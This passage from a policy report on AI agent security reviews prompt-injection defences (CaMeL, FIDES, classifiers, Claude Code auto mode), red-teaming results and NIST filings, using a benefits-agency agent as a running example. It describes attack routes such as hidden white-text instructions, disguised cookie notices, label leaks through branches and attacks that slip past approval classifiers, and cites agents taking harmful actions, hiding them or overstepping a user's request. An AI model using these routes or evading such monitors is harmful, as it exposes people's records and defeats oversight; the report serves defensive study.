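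The remedy was a separate channel for untrusted data between agents. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the channel, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

Labels can also go missing inside one agent. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), labels that follow data but ignore the program's branches are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels branches too, but Garby and colleagues found that it relabels a variable only on the branch the program takes. In a simplified example, a program sets a marker to "rich", changes it if the account balance is low, and sends an email if it still reads "rich". When the balance is high, the marker doesn't change, so it gets no secret label and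 the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write this program himself, which limits the danger, but the flaw shows that someone has to verify the interpreter before relying on it.

Agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would follow its plan and click on it. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click might close a notice or open a hostile site.

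### Cheaper forms of the same idea

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data and checks a policy before each tool call. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model proceed one step at a time and look at untrusted data if it must, after which the policy blocks consequential actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo and none against FIDES with its policies on. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the type of account, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent without policies.

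FIDES can also restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. Such an answer may still be wrong, but it is too short to carry an instruction. The agent can therefore learn whether an email contains a meeting request without exposing its planning model to the email.

A group at Microsoft further reduced the need for human approval with PRUDENTIA, which tells the planning model the policies so that it can plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could ask a person to approve an action. With one model, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, while FIDES completed 50% and an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24%. PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so if an email contains ten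 errands, the user answers one question instead of ten.

Asking fewer questions should reduce consent fatigue. But the zero attack rate in this comparison assumes the person rejects every harmful request, so the guarantee still depends partly on a probabilistic control.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, on an interpreter whose security theorems they proved and checked by computer. Its planning model can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable, in a step visible to auditors. RANDORI completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. Of 1,296 attacked runs, the attack succeeded in two. Both were on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded a successful attack on this task.

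No label could have distinguished the genuine bill from the false one, because both came from the same file and the user had asked the agent to pay the bills in it. The agent could only pay both or refuse both, unless something judged what the file meant.

### When the rule holds and the act is wrong

Unlike the false bill, the calendar message and the inferred salaries that Anthropic described to NIST did not involve an attacker, and neither did a third case in the same filing.

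Suppose a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person. He means the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. If he received 400 emails last month and has 250 from that person, with 30 in both groups, the agent deletes 620 emails instead of 30. It had permission to delete all of them. A rule requiring confirmation for more than 100 deletions would catch this mistake, but it would also interrupt every large clean-up and miss the same misreading in a smaller mailbox.

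The agent that relays a message through a calendar invitation exposes a different weakness. Its operator withheld the email tool, presumably to keep it from contacting people, but withholding one tool doesn't block other ways of contacting them. The operator could forbid text in invitations, but then invitations couldn't include an agenda, and the agent could still use a document title or a comment on a shared file. Operators can't write a rule for every route because nobody has a complete list of them.

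Labels don't protect the salaries that an agent infers from budget documents and offer letters. In systems like FIDES, a document derived from two others is open to anyone who may read both. The user may read the budget and the letters, so the software correctly lets him read whatever the agent derives from them. A rule against combining these documents would protect the salaries, but it would also block a manager who needs to combine them to plan next year's hiring.

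A rule can use only what the enforcement point can observe, such as a recipient, an amount or a label. It can't observe what the user meant, so someone has to infer that from his words and circumstances. If a model does so, its errors become part of the rule, as they did in Progent. Whether an action is right also depends on context. The benefits agency would be right to send the woman's record to her lawyer but not to her former husband. If a court had made him her guardian, it might be right to send it to him too. An official can add an exception for guardians only after thinking of that case.

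Anthropic concludes more broadly that an agent is useful because it finds ways to do a task that nobody spelled out, and that the same ability produces the harm. Tighter rules reduce both the usefulness and the harm. When Costa and colleagues applied strict policies to an ordinary agent, its completion rate fell from 99% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks. Better designs recovered part of that loss, but they addressed only hostile text. Kolluri and colleagues say that such controls don't catch a request that the model has misunderstood.

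### What remains for the correspondence agent

The benefits agency could improve on its four deterministic controls by issuing a token for each letter that lasts ten minutes and covers only the cases in which the case system lists the sender as claimant or representative. The lawyer with six clients would still get answers, and so would the mother if she is listed on her son's case. The man's line of white text would fail because he isn't listed on his former wife's case. This guarantee holds as long as the mail server can verify who sent the letter and the list is correct.

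The guarantee doesn't cover everything the agency wants to protect. The man's own file may include his former wife's income from when they were married, or a later note with her new address. The database can withhold the fields about her, but caseworkers' notes often mention both people in one sentence.

The agency could also adopt CaMeL's separation. It would treat the letter as untrusted and its own standing instruction to answer the mail as the trusted request. The planning model would write a program that looks up the sender's cases, has the reading model choose the type of question from a fixed list, and drafts a reply. The letter could then no longer add an action. But a model would still have to write the reply from the letter and the file, and a check on recipients would not block that reply, because the man is allowed to receive his own file.

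Several decisions would remain even with all of this in place:

| Decision | What a written rule can settle | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| May this person have an answer? | Whether the case lists the sender | Whether to help an unlisted daughter who writes from her father's hospital |
| What does the letter ask? | Which types of question the agent may handle | Which type this is, and whether the wording is a trick |
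| What belongs in the reply? | Which records and fields the agent may open | Which parts of a caseworker's note concern someone else |
| Is the reply right? | Whether dates and sums match the database | Whether the explanation is correct and complete |
| Should an official see it? | Fixed triggers, such as a sum above a limit | Whether an ordinary-looking request could put someone in danger |

The agency could remove nearly all the entries in the last column by limiting the agent to a dozen form letters, which software would fill in from fixed fields. Claimants would get a safe and correct answer when they asked for their payment date, but they would have to wait for an official to explain why a payment had fallen.

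## How often do probabilistic controls fail, in ordinary use and under attack?

An agency that wants its agent to write real replies has to leave some decisions to a model, a classifier or an official, all of which are sometimes wrong. Published miss rates for such controls range from 0% to 100%, and the same control can have a rate near either end. Much of this variation depends on who attacked, how long they kept trying, and what the testers counted.

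### NIST's hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injected instructions. The tests used the AgentDojo benchmark.

The strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to design new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack accounts.

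The agent was the same in both measurements. Anthropic had recently upgraded the model, which made it much more robust against known attacks. The 11% therefore accurately measured its resistance to those attacks but was a very poor guide to what a new attacker could do.

CAISI also tested five attacks, which ranged from making the agent send a harmless email to a stranger to making it steal the user's files and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks fairly consistently and failed to resist others on a later attempt.

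The average also hid large differences between the instructions. The instruction to download and run a malicious program often worked, while large-scale data theft seldom did. The benefits agency would need the success rate for sending a record to the wrong person, which could be much higher or lower than an average over five unrelated instructions.

### Twelve published defences

CAISI's attackers faced a model with no added protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 purpose-built defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests. Each defence faced an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises until it works. Some of these attacks used software that repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and tried to improve it. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in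 an online contest.

Several of the defences aim to stop a chatbot's own user from extracting harmful material. The following ones protect against injected instructions:

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
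| Training (Meta SecAlign) | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Classifiers (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | Have a separate model flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| Classifier (PIGuard) | Same method | 71% |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Run the agent again with a different request and see whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With the attacks supplied by AgentDojo, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the written instructions and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

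The high percentages measure how often attacks had succeeded by the end of a long search, not the chance that a single letter gets through. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much effort it took, so they gave the software a large amount of computing power and each classifier's confidence score. A claimant who writes to the benefits agency never sees such a score. But on a selected set of scenarios and defences, human attackers collectively succeeded in every case even with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

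Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like routine office notices, so a classifier could catch them only by also flagging many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more classifiers did not solve the problem, but they still considered classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Written instructions seem much more effective when the problem comes from the task itself, such as an ambiguous request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user. With the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the share of runs with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions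 from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra had far fewer unintended outcomes without the policy, and adding it reduced them only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same types of attack succeeded whether or not a model had the written defences. The models and instructions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two results are compatible. An instruction can remind a model of something it would have overlooked, but an attacker writes text specifically to outweigh the instruction. If the benefits agency's agent obeys "never disclose another person's record" through a year of ordinary letters, the agency has learned very little about how the agent would treat the line of white text.

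### A public competition

Competitions make models easier to compare because many people attack them under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week competition on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent doing a task such as sorting email, repairing code or operating a website encountered text that the participant controlled. To succeed, the participant usually had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final message to the user.

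Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and they beat every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The gap between them looks quite different depending on the unit of counting:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, out of 37 | 13 (35%) | 37 (100%) |
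| Success rate when the researchers reran 2,679 winning attacks from all models | 2.5% | 45% |

Only 0.5% of attempts got past Claude Opus 4.5, but participants found a successful attack in more than a third of the scenarios. The rate per attempt is useful to an agency that expects a few opportunistic attackers. If an agency has one valuable task and faces a patient attacker, it should care more about whether anyone has found an attack that works on that task.

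The concealment rule also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts. If the correspondence agent sends out the former wife's record, that is a disclosure even if the agent reports it afterwards. The relevant rates for the benefits agency are therefore the higher ones, which count harmful actions whether or not the agent hid them.

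Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. This is a fair reason to expect lower rates from attackers without those advantages. It is less convincing for skilled attackers, because the average includes beginners' attempts and early drafts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also kept finding successful attacks against each model at a roughly steady pace as they made more attempts.

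Attacks often worked on more than one model. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also succeeded against the other models, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. If one model checks another, their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. If the benefits agency's approving model reads the same hostile letter as its agent, an attack that deceives the agent is more likely than the average attack to deceive the approving model too.

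Buyers can't judge a model's resistance to attack from its general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

Several developers of the competing models helped design the competition and write the paper, though participants saw the models under random names. CAISI helped with the method of analysis and is to receive the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such events because models increasingly withstand the known attacks in fixed benchmarks. It also says that comparative tests can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt, but it does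 not suggest an acceptable failure rate.

### What developers report

Developers also publish attack success rates for their own models. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the agent operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

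A vendor could truthfully advertise this model with a miss rate of 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%. The safeguards were worth having, but they prevented only about a quarter of the breaches when an attacker could try 200 times. The figure for many attempts is closer to the benefits agency's situation, because the agency accepts letters from anyone and can't easily stop a person from writing again under another name.

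OpenAI's September card gives the success rates of single and repeated attacks on GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of individual injection attempts succeeded, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks from competitions earlier in the year. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios, as 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

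The improvement is large on both measures. But OpenAI used an automated attacker to train the model and attacks of the same family in its internal test, so an unfamiliar attacker would probably succeed more than 0.21% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks came from people outside the company, but they dated from before the model's release. Neither test included attacks that people had developed against GPT-6 Astra itself. In CAISI's study, developing attacks against the tested model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

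The same caution applies to Google's progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 winning attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference may be real improvement, but participants had designed some of the attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection tests.

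Each of these rates applies to a particular version in a particular configuration, and changing one setting can change the rate. When Kimi K2 reasoned before acting, 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded, compared with 35% when it did not. Results are also hard to compare over time because developers change their tests. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models were scoring close to the maximum, and it warns against directly comparing its figures with most of those in earlier cards. Anthropic told NIST in March that agent security is improving but that there is "no agreed-upon way to measure by how much". It added that organisations in regulated sectors can't make an informed decision to accept the risk until they have standard tests that fit their uses.

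### Classifiers that approve actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. The classifier is similar to the benefits agency's approving model, and it is one of the few controls of this kind with published miss and false alarm rates.

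Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to a classifier for approval. The classifier receives what the user wrote and the action the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions injected into those documents can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans incoming documents and adds a warning for the agent if it finds something suspicious.

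The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. At those rates, if the benefits agency sent 10,000 replies a day, the second stage would reduce the number of good replies held up from 850 to 40. Staff might actually read 40, so the agency could reasonably accept some extra misses.

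The 17% is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 cases. Anthropic also used those 52 cases to tune the first stage. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

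Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several later tests of auto mode, which produced very different rates. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

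The worst result comes from a test of Claude Code's auto mode by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service, and varied how specific each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions. The researchers judged 142 of them dangerous, and auto mode allowed 115 of those (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

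| What auto mode had to catch | Number of cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Not given | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study of human testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Dangerous actions in four routine jobs | 142 | 81% |

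The 81% miss rate covers the whole system, so it would include any dangerous edits to project files, which Anthropic's rules allow without consulting the classifier. A model also did most of the judging of which actions were dangerous, and people checked its work. Even so, the test involved no attacker. Requests that were vague to different degrees were enough to produce a miss rate many times higher than the one Apollo found with deliberate attacks. Agencies therefore have to test such a classifier on their own kind of work, including the unclear requests their users actually send.

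Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch, and the result is mostly evidence about the models. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode.

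Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when a second model reviewed its actions. The review therefore prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures may already have been out of date when Anthropic published them, because OpenAI had by then released a new version of the reviewer.

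### People who approve actions

Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. Measuring how often users miss harmful commands requires showing them commands they should refuse.

Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), a miss rate of 86.4%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

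The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is direct evidence for the consent fatigue that Anthropic and others had described to NIST, and it means a reviewer's miss rate depends on how many decisions the reviewer has already made.

The testers may have been less careful than people with their own files at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other respects.

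According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission system or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so the miss rate of human approval in those sessions was 100%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read proposals that come rarely and concern something they care about. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It argued to NIST that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of an agent, and that people should set the direction, review results and step in when something goes wrong.

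The study with the testers gives a rough estimate of what an agency would gain by requiring approval from both a classifier and a person. The classifier alone missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of those, so 110 would still have passed both checks. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

The benefits agency official who clicks "send" knows the work better than a hired tester and would have to answer for a wrongful disclosure, so she may well do better than 13.6%. But if she approves several hundred replies a day, she will make most of her decisions after the point where the testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty.

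## Should a standard accept a probabilistic control as access control?

A probabilistic control that misses half of all attacks may still be worth having in front of a stronger one, so a high miss rate does not settle whether a federal standard should give it any credit. The organisations that answered NIST's January request took different positions on this. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), counted more than 80 substantive comments. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents agreed less about what a standard should require.

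### Three roles for a probabilistic control

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a control is the sole barrier, an additional barrier or a detector.

A control is a sole barrier against a harm if, when it makes a mistake, no deterministic control would prevent that harm. Suppose the correspondence agent's reply to the man quotes a caseworker's note about his former wife. He is allowed to receive his own file and his address is on the allowlist, so only the approving model and the official who clicks "send" can stop the reply. Two such controls in a row still count as a sole barrier because they often miss the same things, as the classifier and the paid testers did in Anthropic's study.

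A probabilistic control used as an additional barrier has a deterministic control behind it. For example, if a letter contains an instruction to upload a record to a stranger's website, the input classifier may catch it. If it doesn't, the network rule blocks the upload, so the miss does harm only if that rule is faulty.

A detector raises an alarm without blocking anything. For example, the agency could have a model read each day's replies overnight and report suspected disclosures. If the model missed a disclosure, the agency would be no worse off than without a detector, but by the time it caught one, the man would already have the email.

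A control's role depends partly on the harm it is meant to prevent. The input classifier is an additional barrier against the upload, but it is part of the only barrier against the disclosure.

### A deterministic layer outside the model

Perplexity, an AI search company that also runs agents, argued in detail for a deterministic layer in its filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The argument starts with how a model receives instructions. Software marks each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or another source, then joins the pieces into one sequence. Developers train the model to give some sources priority over others, but nothing in the model's architecture prevents it from following a lower-priority instruction. Li and colleagues call these boundaries between sources "a learned convention rather than a hard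 security guarantee".

They therefore want at least one layer of conventional code that can block an action regardless of what the model produces. Their examples include allowlists of tools, rate limits on payments and checks on the format of a tool's inputs. They would also keep classifiers and training, so that fewer attacks reach that layer and fewer of those succeed.

Test results support the core of this argument. Adaptive attacks usually beat the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, while CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in its own tests. The comparison is uneven because CaMeL's tests mostly used ready-made attacks from a benchmark, but rewording an attack would not help an attacker add a step to CaMeL's plan.

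However, a requirement for "at least one" layer is too easy to meet. The correspondence agent would comply because it has four deterministic controls, yet the white line of text could still cause it to disclose the former wife's record. The requirement would have to apply to each harm separately, so that the agency had to name the deterministic control that prevents that disclosure.

Li and colleagues also count human confirmation among the deterministic mechanisms, although they warn that frequent requests tire people out. Software can guarantee that it asks a person but not that the person answers correctly, as Anthropic's testers showed. If NIST also classed human confirmation as deterministic, an agency could meet the requirement by adding an "approve" button.

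Li and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed permissions are hard to specify, verify and maintain. They suggest starting with role-based access control, which NIST researchers developed for human staff and which attaches permissions to a job instead of a person. They would combine it with a limit on accumulated risk. The benefits agency might give each record a risk score and stop the agent once the scores of the records it opened in an hour reached a set total. Software could enforce that total exactly, but if a model assigned the scores, the limit would be only as reliable as the model.

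Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike, like Perplexity, want a deterministic layer. They also report that Elastic, a data-search company, proposed a monitoring centre that learns how an agent normally behaves, isolates the agent when it deviates and reverses its actions.

The other two organisations asked for less than this grouping suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, recommended combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), but did not ask NIST to require either. The security company CrowdStrike, in its *Request for Information Response* (2026), recommended linking each agent to the person who created it, detecting unusual behaviour and enforcing policies across the organisation. It did not ask for a deterministic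 layer there, but it sent NIST two filings, and Wallsten and Oh Lam may have relied on the other.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also report that respondents rejected "the model will refuse" as a control. TechNet (2026), a trade association, listed refusal of high-risk actions among the baseline protections for a model, in addition to strict permissions and sandboxing. These views are compatible because refusal can be useful alongside other barriers, even though it is a poor sole barrier.

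### Measurement instead of mandates

Anthropic told NIST that an agent has four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs it step by step, and the environment that confines it. Controls in each layer catch different failures, so Anthropic argued that a secure system needs several kinds of control, not just more of one kind.

Some useful checks have no deterministic equivalent. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants. A fixed rule could require a question before every tenth action, but it could not detect when the user's meaning was unclear. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked but did not, which an agency would need to know before relying on the behaviour.

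CCIA (2026), another trade association, compared deterministic controls to a car's seatbelts and brakes, and reasoning-based defences to a driver who notices a hazard. The comparison also supports Perplexity's argument, since carmakers must install seatbelts regardless of the driver's skill.

Anthropic wanted NIST to define terms, develop tests and share evidence, and to avoid prescribing designs while the technology is changing quickly. The company thought NIST could standardise tests of models and classifiers more easily than tests of approval screens and other features that differ between products. CrowdStrike warned that prescriptive standards lead companies to meet narrow criteria instead of improving security. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the trade associations also wanted voluntary guidance that does not prescribe methods.

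These objections are convincing against a standard that required one particular design. CaMeL, for example, leaves many tasks unfinished, and a better design may replace it. The objections are weaker against a requirement for some deterministic limit, because an agency could choose among allowlists, rate limits, sandboxes and other methods. They are weaker still against a maximum miss rate, which would let the agency choose any design that met it.

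Measurement alone would give the authorizing official a more trustworthy miss rate, but no guidance on whether that rate is low enough. Anthropic allowed for more than measurement, suggesting that government could, where appropriate, put "measurement expectations into regulatory frameworks".

Anthropic and Perplexity agree more than their recommendations suggest. Anthropic wrote that designs which "depend on perfect model behavior will eventually fail", and it relies on the execution environment for hard limits. It also believes no single setting is right for every product, because a tightly confined agent can safely have more freedom than one with broad access. The two companies differ mainly on whether NIST should tell everyone to have such limits.

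### The Intrinsic Access Control proposal

Nicholls, a solutions architect at the networking company Cohesive Networks, proposed instead that NIST recognise an agent's own restraint as a distinct class of access control and assess it by separate methods. He calls this class Intrinsic Access Control, or InAC. He named Claude as a co-submitter of his filing.

His formal definition has eight elements. The first three are a set of agents, the objects they may act on, and norms, which are rules in ordinary language such as "never disclose another person's record". A compliance function, C(s, n), gives the probability that agent s follows norm n. The other four are an alignment score for each agent, a ranking of authority that puts the system's designer above its operator and the operator above other agents, a set of roles, and a function that assigns those roles over time.

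Under InAC, the agent makes each access decision by interpreting the norms that apply, so the same request can have different outcomes. The agent is both the subject of the control and its enforcer, so there is no reference monitor. Nicholls writes in *InAC Security (NIST RFI)*, on his own website, that such a control therefore "fails open", meaning the action goes ahead when the control fails.

His Enforcement Location Principle requires deterministic enforcement at the boundaries between trust domains, where parties or systems with different levels of authority meet. Norms may govern behaviour inside a domain. Observation, such as logging and detecting unusual behaviour, has to cover both the boundaries and the domains themselves. Under this rule, an agency should not rely on an agent's instructions to verify who is writing to the agent.

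Nicholls examined the public documentation of nine agent platforms, including products from AWS, Microsoft and Google, without contacting the vendors. He concluded that all nine rely on norms between their deterministic checks and break at least one of his placement rules.

He also proposed adding a family of five controls to SP 800-53. They cover documenting the norms, assessing threats, monitoring in proportion to reliance on the norms, verifying the agent's alignment, and responding to incidents. An assessor would identify the deterministic checks, estimate compliance with each norm, flag any norm with compliance below 90%, and then examine how quickly the agency would detect a violation.

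### The numbers and the proof

Nicholls put an agent's overall resistance to attack at 40% to 65%. He said this was an analyst's estimate and that he had designed a benchmark but not yet run it. The estimate does not obviously follow from his figures for six categories of attack, whose ranges average about 22% to 62%.

Some of those attacks also have little to do with restraint. His fastest route to full control takes three steps and less than five seconds, and it begins when an attacker claims the name of a trusted agent in a system that never verifies names. Ordinary cryptographic credentials would stop this.

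He also calculated that an agent with 90% compliance on each of ten norms would comply with all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10), assuming that the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the rate of full compliance could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It would be 90% if the agent always broke all ten norms together, and 0% if it never broke two at once, because each occasion would then bring exactly one violation.

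Measured results do support his broader point that following a whole set of rules is difficult. Notes by Lex's blog post *LLM agents do not reliably follow company policies* describes a 2026 study by Panavas and colleagues in which the best agent satisfied every criterion in 36.2% of trials. The closeness to 35% is a coincidence, because the study used different criteria and did not test whether failures were independent.

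The independence assumption causes more trouble in his formula for a single decision, which multiplies the agent's chances of breaking each norm that forbids an action. With two norms at 90% compliance each, the action would go ahead 1% of the time. If the benefits agency wrote its prohibition on disclosure ten times, the formula would put the chance of disclosure at one in ten billion, but a letter that persuaded the agent to ignore one copy would probably persuade it to ignore them all.

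The compliance function also leaves out what the agent is reading. In CAISI's hijacking study, the same agent resisted ready-made and new attacks at very different rates. An assessor entering one number for "never disclose another person's record" would have no good way to choose between two such rates. The function would need a third input that describes the letters and who wrote them.

Nicholls argues that InAC can't be reduced to any combination of five older models: discretionary, mandatory, role-based, attribute-based and policy-based access control. In his proof sketch, each older model separates the enforcer from the subject, and no combination of them can produce a model in which the two are the same. This conclusion follows almost directly from his definitions. The same argument would apply to a human claims clerk who is allowed to open every file but opens only those she needs.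 Security engineers have always depended on such people without calling their honesty a model of access control, and SP 800-53 deals with them mainly through training and personnel security.

Agents also need more attention than human staff. Li and colleagues note that computer security has allowed people broad access because most act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people work relatively slowly. An agent can use its permissions much faster than a person can, and the agency can't threaten it with dismissal.

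Nicholls's claim that norms can't hold against every attack has firmer support. Vassilev's proof in May reached a similar conclusion about guardrails.

### Is the classification useful?

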